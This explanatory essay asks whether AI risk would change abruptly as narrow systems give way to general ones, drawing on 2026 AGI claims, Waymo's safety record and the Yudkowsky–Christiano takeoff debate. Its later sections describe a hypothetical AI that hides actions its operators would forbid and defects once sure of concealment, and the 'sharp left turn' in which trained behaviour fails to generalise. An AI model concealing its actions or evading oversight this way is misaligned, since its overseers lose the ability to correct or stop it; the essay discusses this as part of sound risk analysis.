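# From narrow to general AI: would the risk of automation change abruptly?

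## What counts as narrow, general and discontinuous

Automation moves work from people to machines. For most of its history, each kind of machine took over one job or part of one, as with tractors for ploughing and calculators for sums. Artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that builds software for tasks that otherwise take human thought, began in much the same way, with one program for chess and another for recognising images. Since the early 2020s, companies have also sold single systems that write, translate, program and operate a computer. Some of these companies aim to build a system that could do nearly all the mental work people do, including AI research and the supervision of other machines. People disagree about whether such a system would bring a new danger suddenly, bring one slowly, or only add to the old ones. They disagree partly about facts and partly because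 they use a few words, above all "general" and "discontinuous", in several senses.

### Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and AGI

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. A self-driving taxi that works in a few mapped cities is narrow because, although it may drive better than its passengers, it cannot do unrelated tasks such as checking their tax returns. General-purpose AI is a model or system that can do many kinds of task, though not necessarily all that people can do. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is an example. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, describes a demonstration in which the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

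Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. There is no undisputed example, but a single such system could do any desk job in a firm, from payroll to patent law, as well as a competent person. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, an organisation that builds puzzle tests for AI, instead defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system that had memorised every existing job would meet the first definition but could fail the second if it learned new skills less efficiently than people do.

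In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said that generality is, at least in principle, a matter of degree. A program that plays one Atari video game well is narrower than one that plays them all well, and easier to build. Garfinkel thought that other properties might also grow by degrees, such as the length of time over which a system acts and how independently it works.

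Breadth is also separate from skill. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, denies that even today's models qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet first. Agüera y Arcas has a case if breadth is the only measure, but a barely articulate system takes over very little work, however many subjects it covers.

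### The announcements of September 2026

The term AGI is so loose that a company can announce it without being plainly right or wrong. At the press briefing for Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this remark as a sign that the term now belongs to marketing. Within days Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train Astra, declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, and TechSpot pointed to his commercial interest in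 the title of its article, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, points this out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and adds that no generally accepted test exists. Researchers have proposed many, from Alan Turing's imitation game to a list of ten varied tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Astra's results on existing tests are uneven. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a set of research-level mathematics problems and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line tasks. The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. For example, a proposed solution to a famous problem in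 fluid mechanics, which OpenAI disclosed at about the same time, came from a different and more capable internal model.

ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI, although it had some of the most striking results. Its test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the set-up that ARC Prize uses to compare all companies' models, and 99.9% in a set-up that let it use OpenAI's own methods for carrying its reasoning forward. With those methods, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a step change in what leading models can do, but it had said when it launched the test that a full score would not prove AGI. The test environments also have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world.

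Later claims have been bolder but no more exact. On 22 November 2026, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, had arrived, but he named no model and offered no evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, replied that "level 5" self-driving, in which a car needs no human help in any conditions, still does not exist, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. His objection is about how efficiently AI learns, which is also central to ARC Prize's definition. In an essay of 30 November, described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI treated superintelligence as something still to be built and proposed limits on how capable it should become relative to people.

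### What automation puts at risk

Automation risk is the harm that comes from handing work to machines. It has four parts.

- **Accidents.** A system does its job badly, as when a self-driving car misreads a junction.
- **Misuse.** A system does its job well for someone with bad intentions. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model at a "critical" level in cybersecurity, which means that it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A burglar would value that as much as a security firm.
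- **Loss of control.** People can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.
- **Loss of income and influence.** A driver whose firm buys driverless lorries loses a wage. If machines did most work, people in general could lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers much the same ground but groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable behaviour and loss of control, while systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. When asking whether risk would change abruptly, it makes sense to separate unreliability from loss of control. After an accident, however bad, people can withdraw the machine, find the fault and fix it. Loss of control removes that remedy, so the usual way societies have made machines safer stops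 working.

### Three meanings of a break

Someone who predicts an abrupt change in risk may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim may be that ability jumps, meaning that a new system performs well above the past trend. Or it may be only that ability rises fast. For example, if the length of the longest task an AI system can finish doubles every four months, a system that manages one-hour tasks this January would be followed by one that manages eight-hour tasks next January and 64-hour tasks the January after. People would find this startling, but it isn't a jump because each system is on the trend. Finally, the claim may be that the danger changes in kind, meaning that AI begins to cause harm through a mechanism that earlier systems lacked.

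A jump in ability and a new mechanism of harm can each occur without the other. If translation software made ten years' worth of expected progress overnight, the danger would still be mistranslation, though it would happen less often. But if AI systems grew steadily better at unsupervised work, eventually nobody might be able to check what they did, and that would be a new mechanism of harm.

For jumps there is a measure. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by a group that studies past technologies for hints about AI, calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes some measure of progress substantially above what the past trend would lead one to expect. The size of the jump is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. With steady progress the sum is simple:

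size of jump in years = (new score − previous best) ÷ (usual gain per year)

If the best score on a test has risen by 4 points a year and now stands at 40, a new program that scores 64 represents 24 ÷ 4 = 6 years of progress at once. In AI Impacts' own example, the ratings of chess programs jumped in 2007 by a bit more than five years' worth of earlier gains.

Whether an advance counts as discontinuous depends on how one draws the trend, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it uses judgement there. Suppose a score went 25, 50, 100 in successive years, then rose to 800 in a single advance. Someone who sees a yearly doubling counts three doublings, or a jump of three years. Someone who projects the latest gain of 50 points a year gets 700 ÷ 50 = 14 years. AI Impacts regards jumps of more than about ten years as rare in the history of technology, so the choice of trend determines whether this advance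 looks exceptional. Anyone who claims that AI has or has not jumped therefore needs to give the trend line they used.

Two cases fall outside the measure. The first is a count that starts at zero. The number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which amounts to infinitely many years of progress but is uninteresting. The "number of AGI systems" will jump in the same way, if it has not already, because a definition with a threshold guarantees a first crossing. It is more useful to ask whether a broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, jumps at the same time. The second case is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Strictly, this is not a discontinuity, because each step comes only a little faster than the last, but AI Impacts grants that a fast enough loop would look much like one to the people living through it.

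The distinction between a jump and a fast trend matters in practice. A true jump could give one company or state a decisive advantage, or make the outcome depend on a single release. A fast trend is less likely to do either, and people can extrapolate it, but it may still move faster than legislatures can respond.

### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

The claim that "AGI will bring a jump" is ambiguous, because the jump could come before AGI or after it. Garfinkel separated the two possibilities in 2020. The hypothesis of sudden emergence, a term that the wiki entry *Sudden emergence* credits to a report of his, holds that AGI appears abruptly in a world that had only minor AI systems before it. The hypothesis of an explosive aftermath holds that ability rises sharply soon after AGI exists, however gradually AGI arrived. People who speak of a "hard takeoff" often leave it unclear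 which they mean.

In the interview, Garfinkel calls the picture behind sudden emergence "brain in a box", a term he borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue in detail that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. In this picture, AI progresses for some time without changing the world much, producing systems that each do one specific thing, such as driving a car or diagnosing diseases from images. Then, over perhaps a month or even a single day, one system appears that is about as capable as a person along most dimensions, almost a human brain sitting on a computer. Garfinkel complains that the classic writings on AI risk often take this lead-up for granted and focus on what happens afterward. They argue that people could run the human-like system on far more computing power, or let it rewrite its own code, so that it gets better at AI research and can then improve further.

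Neither hypothesis implies the other. A human-like system could appear suddenly and then improve at an ordinary pace. Or AGI could arrive without surprise after decades of ever broader systems, with a feedback loop starting only then.

Garfinkel describes two alternatives to the brain in a box. In the first, "smooth expansion", AI systems take on more tasks each year and individual systems grow broader. By the time one system can do everything a person can, AI already outperforms people at most things, and many other powerful systems exist. AI Impacts' discussion of driving gives a smaller example. By the time a car is safe in all circumstances, it may be far better than any human at noticing bicycles, because being safe in all circumstances depends on the last skill to reach human level. The second alternative comes from Garfinkel's colleague Eric Drexler, who argued that specialised systems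 often outperform general ones and that very general systems might never play a large role. Garfinkel thought that a messier mixture, gradual but hard to describe, was perhaps the most likely.

Lempel asked whether smooth expansion just means that every industry gets its own equivalent of self-driving cars. Garfinkel thought this would give a distorted picture. Someone who pictured industrialisation as the old economy with tractors in place of ploughmen would have missed railways and tanks. Automation replaces workers in existing roles, but it also creates abilities that no worker had, and new jobs around them.

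His criticism addressed arguments and included no measurements, and he made it before general-purpose systems were in wide use. The brain-in-a-box story begins in a world with only minor AI systems, which is no longer the world we live in. Before there was any AGI that people agreed on, OpenAI judged one model's hacking abilities serious enough to restrict the strongest of them to a small group of testers. A large jump from here is still possible, and so is explosive progress after it.

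### Four positions

The main positions differ on whether AI ability will jump and whether the danger will change in kind. Two of them, compared in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, predict a new kind of danger but disagree about the jump. Yudkowsky expects a sudden takeoff, which would give little warning. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects a gradual one, in which people could test systems slightly below human level and bring governments in, but competition among many companies and states would shape the outcome and no one could steer it. The third position is that there will be neither a jump nor a new kind of danger. The fourth is that breadth is the wrong measure, since a narrow system can be dangerous and a broad one safe.

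| Position | Does ability jump above its trend? | Does the danger change in kind? |
|---|---|---|
| General ability arrives suddenly, and the danger with it | Yes | Yes, at about the same moment |
| Progress is gradual, but the danger changes in kind | No, though it may rise very fast | Yes, in the course of that rise |
| General AI continues ordinary automation | No | No; the familiar harms may grow in scale |
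| Generality is the wrong thing to measure | It depends on the ability in question; a jump in breadth would settle little | It can, but because of what a system is able and permitted to do, not because of its breadth |

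## Why the danger of a self-driving car is bounded

The self-driving taxi is a good example of narrow automation to compare with AGI. Driving mistakes can kill people, driverless cars already carry paying passengers, and regulators have years of records of their mistakes. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States. Its cars have driven into floods, past stopped school buses and through roadworks. But even a very bad mistake by one car hurts only the people in and around it. Some of the reasons lie in the car itself and others in the rules and people around it.

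### What keeps the harm small

An operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers design a self-driving system. It limits the conditions that engineers have to test, and regulators can narrow it. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo operated in 15 US cities in November 2026. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit because its cars kept entering construction zones. The taxis kept running on surface streets, so the state had removed only the part of the job that the cars did badly.

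A self-driving car can steer, brake and accelerate, but it can't open a bank account, hire someone or copy its software onto another machine. The harm one car can do therefore depends on its weight, its speed and how many people are within reach.

When a self-driving car encounters something its software can't handle, the car can usually stop. A stationary car isn't always safe, but stopping removes most of the energy that would injure someone. An aircraft's autopilot has no equally simple fallback. The car can also contact a human agent, who supplies information about a confusing scene. Waymo still counts the car as autonomous when this happens, and says remote help is one reason the company has been able to expand safely.

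Other limits apply after something goes wrong. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, makes robotaxi companies report any contact that causes injury or damage, including minor scrapes that a human driver would not report to the police. It also oversees recalls, which for a robotaxi usually means new software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company tightened its weather and map restrictions and gave all 3,791 affected cars an interim update that same day. A manufacturer that has sold its cars, by contrast, must first reach thousands of owners.

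Finally, Waymo expands in steps, with closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads. A fault that appears among a hundred cars in one city can be fixed before Waymo has thousands of cars in fifteen cities, which is one reason some people see self-driving as a model for the slow, safe adoption of AI in general.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked whether companies could prove their cars were safe simply by driving them. The easiest case is a car that has no fatal crashes during the test.

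Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile. The chance of driving one mile without such a failure is 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. The longer the clean record, the harder it is to believe that F is high. Testers can claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F once a clean record would have had only a 1 − C chance of occurring at that rate:

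(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(1 − C) ÷ F

The last step works because ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so F is 0.0000000109. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, and 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

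That would show only that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were in fact 20% better, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles. Evidence about more common harms arrives earlier than evidence about the worst harm because it takes far less driving. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury is enough to show that the cars are no worse than people on reported injuries, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash is enough to show the same for reported crashes.

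Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove safety before release. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) pointed out that a fleet of 10,000 cars would cover the required 275 million miles in six weeks, so wide deployment "will be the true test". The public would then be on the road during the experiment, which is more or less what happened. In early 2026 Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles take about 16 months.

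The formula rests on three assumptions. The first is that each mile is an independent draw with the same chance of failure. The second is that the environment is stable enough for past miles to be a guide to future ones, but a new city, a snowstorm or a new software release can weaken that link. The human benchmark also changes. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.34 in 2022, which would cut the 275 million miles to about 224 million. The third assumption is that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. This is easy to accept for a robotaxi whose test record is its ordinary service, but much less certain for general AI agents.

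### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death. The reduction varies a lot by type of crash.

| Type of crash, where someone was injured | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's actual number | Difference |
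|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Rear-end crashes fell least, and in most of them the Waymo is the car in front. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that were serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an independent preprint covering several companies, found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, while human drivers did both equally often.

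Any such comparison depends on the human baseline. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that its taxis use, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. For the count of all injuries, it also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to police, and raises the human rate accordingly. That correction is reasonable, but without it the 82% reduction would be roughly 74%.

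Other studies also find fewer crashes or claims, but the size of the reduction varies. According to Waymo's summary, a peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent cars with modern safety aids. The most independent study, which Jang cites, also found the smallest reduction. In it, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that should be reported to the police. These are different and generally milder crashes, so the result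 doesn't contradict the 82%.

Critics have objected that robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. Jang's data partly support this. About half of the driverless crashes involved an empty car, which explained about 42% of the apparent gap in how often a serious crash injured someone. But that gap doesn't reflect how often crashes happen. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its car, and that crashes that set off an airbag, which inflates whether or not anyone is on board, fell by about as much as injury crashes did.

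The Verge Today (2026) reported a different complaint from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group. The group says that all the miles Waymo has driven amount to about 0.004% of what Americans drive in a year. This is a weak objection for injuries, because the comparison depends on the number of crashes on each side and the size of the difference, and both are large enough. A better objection is that the baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't make the equivalent comparison with sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

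### What it can't yet show about deaths

The complaint about mileage is right for deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge them separately, and it counts them together with serious injuries. The 95% reduction in that combined group is encouraging, but deaths alone could follow a different pattern.

The 275-million-mile test is also inconclusive. Waymo has driven roughly that far, but the test requires that there be no fatal crashes, and the combined figures don't show whether Waymo has had any. Kalra and Paddock also give a version of their formula that allows for failures. With one fatal crash, it would take about 435 million miles to show a rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million miles, and with three it would take about 711 million.

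At that rate, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths. Chance alone could easily make it one or five, so even an exact count for Waymo would be weak evidence that its cars were better or worse than human drivers. The comparison would also be rough, because a record like Waymo's would count a fatal crash between two cars against each of them, whereas the national rate counts each death only once and includes driving on freeways and country roads. The data on deaths are therefore not yet enough to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers or more.

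### Where the limits strain

Stopping is the most important fallback, but it sometimes causes danger. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. There was no shoulder, so it stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Understanding AI, which describes the crash, found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious, often stopping in the wrong place.

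A car can also be wrong to move again after a crash. In October 2023, a human-driven vehicle in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The Cruise car braked, but she ended up underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the side of the road. Two years later, a Waymo in Arizona made the opposite mistake. After a teenager got out while it was moving, it ran over his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes. Pulling over and staying put are both sensible after most crashes, but a driver who understood what was under the wheels would have known to stay put in the first case and move in the second.

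The Cruise case also exposed a weakness in crash reporting, which depends heavily on what companies tell regulators. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. Even honest accounts have gaps. Jang looked at crashes where the company had recorded on the official form that an airbag went off, and found that at least 18% of the written accounts didn't mention it.

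Recalls can fail too. By December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its stopped school buses, one of them moments after a student had crossed in front of the car (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025). Waymo told KSAT that updates completed by 17 November had made its cars better than human drivers in this respect (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after that date (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If so, the recall process did eventually work, but months later than the company had announced.

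Something similar happened with construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled 3,871 cars in June, after at least 13 had driven onto closed sections of freeway, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). It made changes and resumed freeway rides. On 5 November, three of its cars entered the same closed work zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reported. Nobody was hurt in either incident. Within the week, the California DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended its freeway service across the country. Its safety statistics were also least informative about freeways, because the human baseline excludes them.

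### When the whole fleet makes the same mistake

Three cars in one work zone are a small example of correlated failure, in which many copies of a system fail at once from the same cause. Human drivers make many mistakes, but one driver's tiredness doesn't make another driver tired. Waymo's cars share their software, so one defect can affect all of them. In the flooding recall, NHTSA estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect.

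The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 was a larger case. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists it among the company's troubles because robotaxis shut down during the outage. A blackout can put out traffic lights across a district, so that many cars face the same unusual situation within minutes. If they all request remote help, there can be more requests than the staff can handle, and a fallback that works well for one car can leave stationary cars throughout a neighbourhood.

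This undermines the assumption that failures are independent. Waymo's 271 million miles include many ordinary intersections but very few citywide blackouts. A thousand cars crossing a city on the same dry Tuesday add many miles to the record but no evidence of how the fleet would cope with a flood. The useful measure for failures of this kind is the number of blackouts, floods and similar events the fleet has been through, which is small.

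Even a correlated failure can do only limited harm. In the cases so far, the cars stopped or drove where they shouldn't have, and the company or the state could take all of them, fewer than 4,000, off the road. The worst case is probably a deliberate attack. Kalra and Paddock listed crashes caused by cyberattacks among the new risks of autonomous vehicles, and someone who took over the system that updates every car in a day could spread a dangerous instruction just as quickly. The result could be terrible, but the harm would still be limited to what cars can do by crashing.

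### Does driving need general intelligence?

A car can drive itself safely without general intelligence. Waymo's software has driven hundreds of millions of miles with fewer injuries than human drivers cause, yet no one seriously claims that it could do most human jobs. Its record contradicts the strong form of an older view, which held that safe driving requires general intelligence because drivers have to understand other people's intentions. Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars were unable to handle many of the difficult situations that people meet in a lifetime of driving.

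A weaker version of the argument still holds. Kalra and Paddock explain that the industry's standard terms distinguish "high automation", in which a car needs no human help under certain conditions, from "full automation", in which it can drive wherever and whenever a person could. Waymo offers high automation, and LeCun says that full automation, or "level 5" driving, still does not exist. Waymo's present record is little evidence of how its cars would handle snow, for instance, because the cities it covers get hardly any.

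Many of the remaining mistakes also involve knowing what a scene means. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one of Waymo's recalls in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Most people would realise that the officer was still there directing traffic. Better narrow software may solve this, as it has solved many other problems, so the mistake doesn't prove that driving everywhere needs AGI. Waymo has managed without AGI by choosing where its cars drive and keeping people available to help with some of the scenes that confuse the cars.

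## The view that general ability arrives suddenly, and the danger with it

Waymo's engineers built software that only drives. In a written debate about how AI would develop (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a company whose AI is general enough to drive anywhere and do many other things. In his scenario, the same technology ends the world within the few years that regulators would normally take to approve the car.

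Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. Both are very pessimistic. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky announced in April 2022 that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke.

The case for a sudden change starts from the idea that general intelligence is a single ability that someone could discover at a particular time. Once a system has it, the ability works in every field, from physics to persuasion, without separate training for each. Systems without it may be impressive, but they give little sign of what is coming. If this is right, the danger arrives with the ability, because a system that can master biology and engineering may also be able to take over, and nobody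 will have practised controlling anything like it.

Christiano counts AI's takeoff as gradual if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so people would live through years of extraordinary change before the most extreme change. Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds.

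### Chimpanzees and humans

The best evidence for a single general ability is the history of our own species. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, and natural selection had time to add only a modest number of genes after they split, yet only humans build nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" but less than 10% of the environmental impact. His percentages are rhetorical, but the contrast between similar brains and very different impact is real.

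Natural selection favored skills like chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals in our ancestors, yet much the same brains later coped with metallurgy and nuclear physics. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in the design of a mind can greatly increase its ability across many fields at once. AI developers might come across such a change too.

Christiano replies that a process of selection tends to improve steadily whatever it selects for, while other traits can change abruptly. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, and technological skill was a by-product for our ancestors, so it could appear suddenly. AI developers select for usefulness directly. If generality is very useful, they will accept slow or expensive systems to get some of it early, and the first general systems will be weaker than people.

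AI Impacts makes a similar reply and adds that humans may owe their success more to groups than to individual brains. Language lets people pass on discoveries, so no one has to invent metallurgy alone. If so, one human and one chimpanzee could differ much less than their societies do. A related argument is that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having bigger brains, so AI could improve dramatically with more computing hardware. AI Impacts answers that if extra hardware helped that much, developers would already be using as much as they could get.

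Yudkowsky concedes part of this. He expects progress to look "at least somewhat different" when people select for generality, and finds it plausible that the first general AI will be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But he argues that we can't infer from this how long AI would stay at a moderate level. A company can run a working program on a hundred times as many chips, whereas a working brain can't gain a hundred times as many neurons overnight. He also complains that Christiano gives a reason the human case might not apply, then simply assumes progress will be smooth.

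The human case shows that a steep rise is possible, but it happened only once and under different selection, so it can't show how likely one is when developers are aiming for general ability. The first large language models fit Christiano's account better, since they were broad long before they were very capable. Yudkowsky thought their breadth was shallow, the result of memorising huge numbers of overlapping patterns, and that a deeper kind of generality had yet to be found. On that view his argument could still be right, but the breadth of existing systems can't count as evidence for it.

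### A missing component

AI research might have everything it needs for general intelligence except one part. In Yudkowsky's sketch, chimpanzees already have perception, memory, practical skills and a stock of concepts, and adding reflection produces a human. If AI lacked a part like that, the team that supplied it could see its system's ability rise very quickly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if one key insight eluded programmers for a long time, AI might go from below human level to far above it once they found it.

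The missing part could be simple. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives an example from the history of neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. For decades, most networks used a complicated function called a sigmoid at each unit, which made networks with many layers hard to train. A much better replacement keeps a number if it is positive and otherwise returns zero. Researchers could have written this function down without new hardware, but they took decades to discover, test and popularize it.

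Nuclear reactors show how a small improvement can have a large effect. In a reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. Suppose a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons. If each generation is 0.1% smaller than the last, about 7 neutrons are left after 5,000 generations, but if each is 0.1% larger, there are about 148,000. The two reactors could be almost identical, but only the second keeps a reaction going. Yudkowsky uses the comparison mainly for AI that improves AI, but he thinks other kinds of progress can have thresholds too.

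Christiano agrees that single projects often go from failing to working when somebody fixes one thing. He thinks this rarely happens to the best system in a well-funded field, because many capable people have already looked for the easy gains. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is one of Yudkowsky's main examples of a jump. Christiano attributes it to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard, and thinks it was worth only a few years of progress. He expected AI to attract far too much investment for this to happen again with AGI.

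Yudkowsky's best answer is that companies might spend enormous sums on AI in general but neglect some odd approach, and then one of them might put a billion dollars into it when nobody had yet spent a tenth as much. Christiano's argument can't rule that out, but it does make it less likely, because competitors would have to overlook something very valuable and then fail to copy it in time. AI Impacts adds that people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare, so an idea's simplicity isn't enough reason to expect a large jump.

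### Why earlier systems might give little warning

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system will have a slightly weaker predecessor. The first nuclear reactor, for example, could almost sustain a reaction an hour before it did. But he denies that a predecessor with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect.

One reason is that an AI system's effects also depend on the world around it. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he says, and most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it. A program that designed one in an hour would therefore hardly change economic figures, even if it were a step towards something dangerous.

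Another reason is that an AI system's behaviour could change much more than its ability. Suppose a system has a goal its operators would forbid, and can hide 95% of its actions from them. It has good reason not to pursue the goal, because they would probably catch it. A successor that is certain it can hide everything has no such reason. The successor is only slightly better at concealment, but the operators would go from seeing perfect obedience to losing control.

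Christiano argued that thresholds like these would still produce earlier, weaker cases. If one system can improve itself enormously in a day, a system built years earlier should have been able to do it in a month, and that earlier system would have changed the world first. He also complained that Yudkowsky's view ruled out very little in advance. When he asked whether it would be surprising if AI were "a pretty big deal" in ten years without AGI, Yudkowsky said it would be mildly surprising at most. Yudkowsky thought people might see self-driving cars, much better coding software and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions before the end.

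The success of general-purpose AI neither refutes nor confirms Yudkowsky's view. Astra's hacking skills show that the simplest version of the claim about warnings is wrong. A narrower version survives, which is that weaker systems reveal what AI can do but not how a stronger system would act once it could get away with misbehaving.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that at some point an AI system's abilities will carry over to fields far outside its training, while the good behaviour its makers trained into it will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn". If he is right, a stronger system may stop pursuing what its makers intend, which is the aim of alignment.

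His main analogy is again evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. This selection gave them a taste for rich food and a desire for sex, which worked well enough for a long time. When people became clever enough to understand what evolution had been selecting for, they did not adopt it as their goal. They invented condoms and kept enjoying good food for its own sake. People had become able to reach the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, but their desires were no longer tied to leaving descendants.

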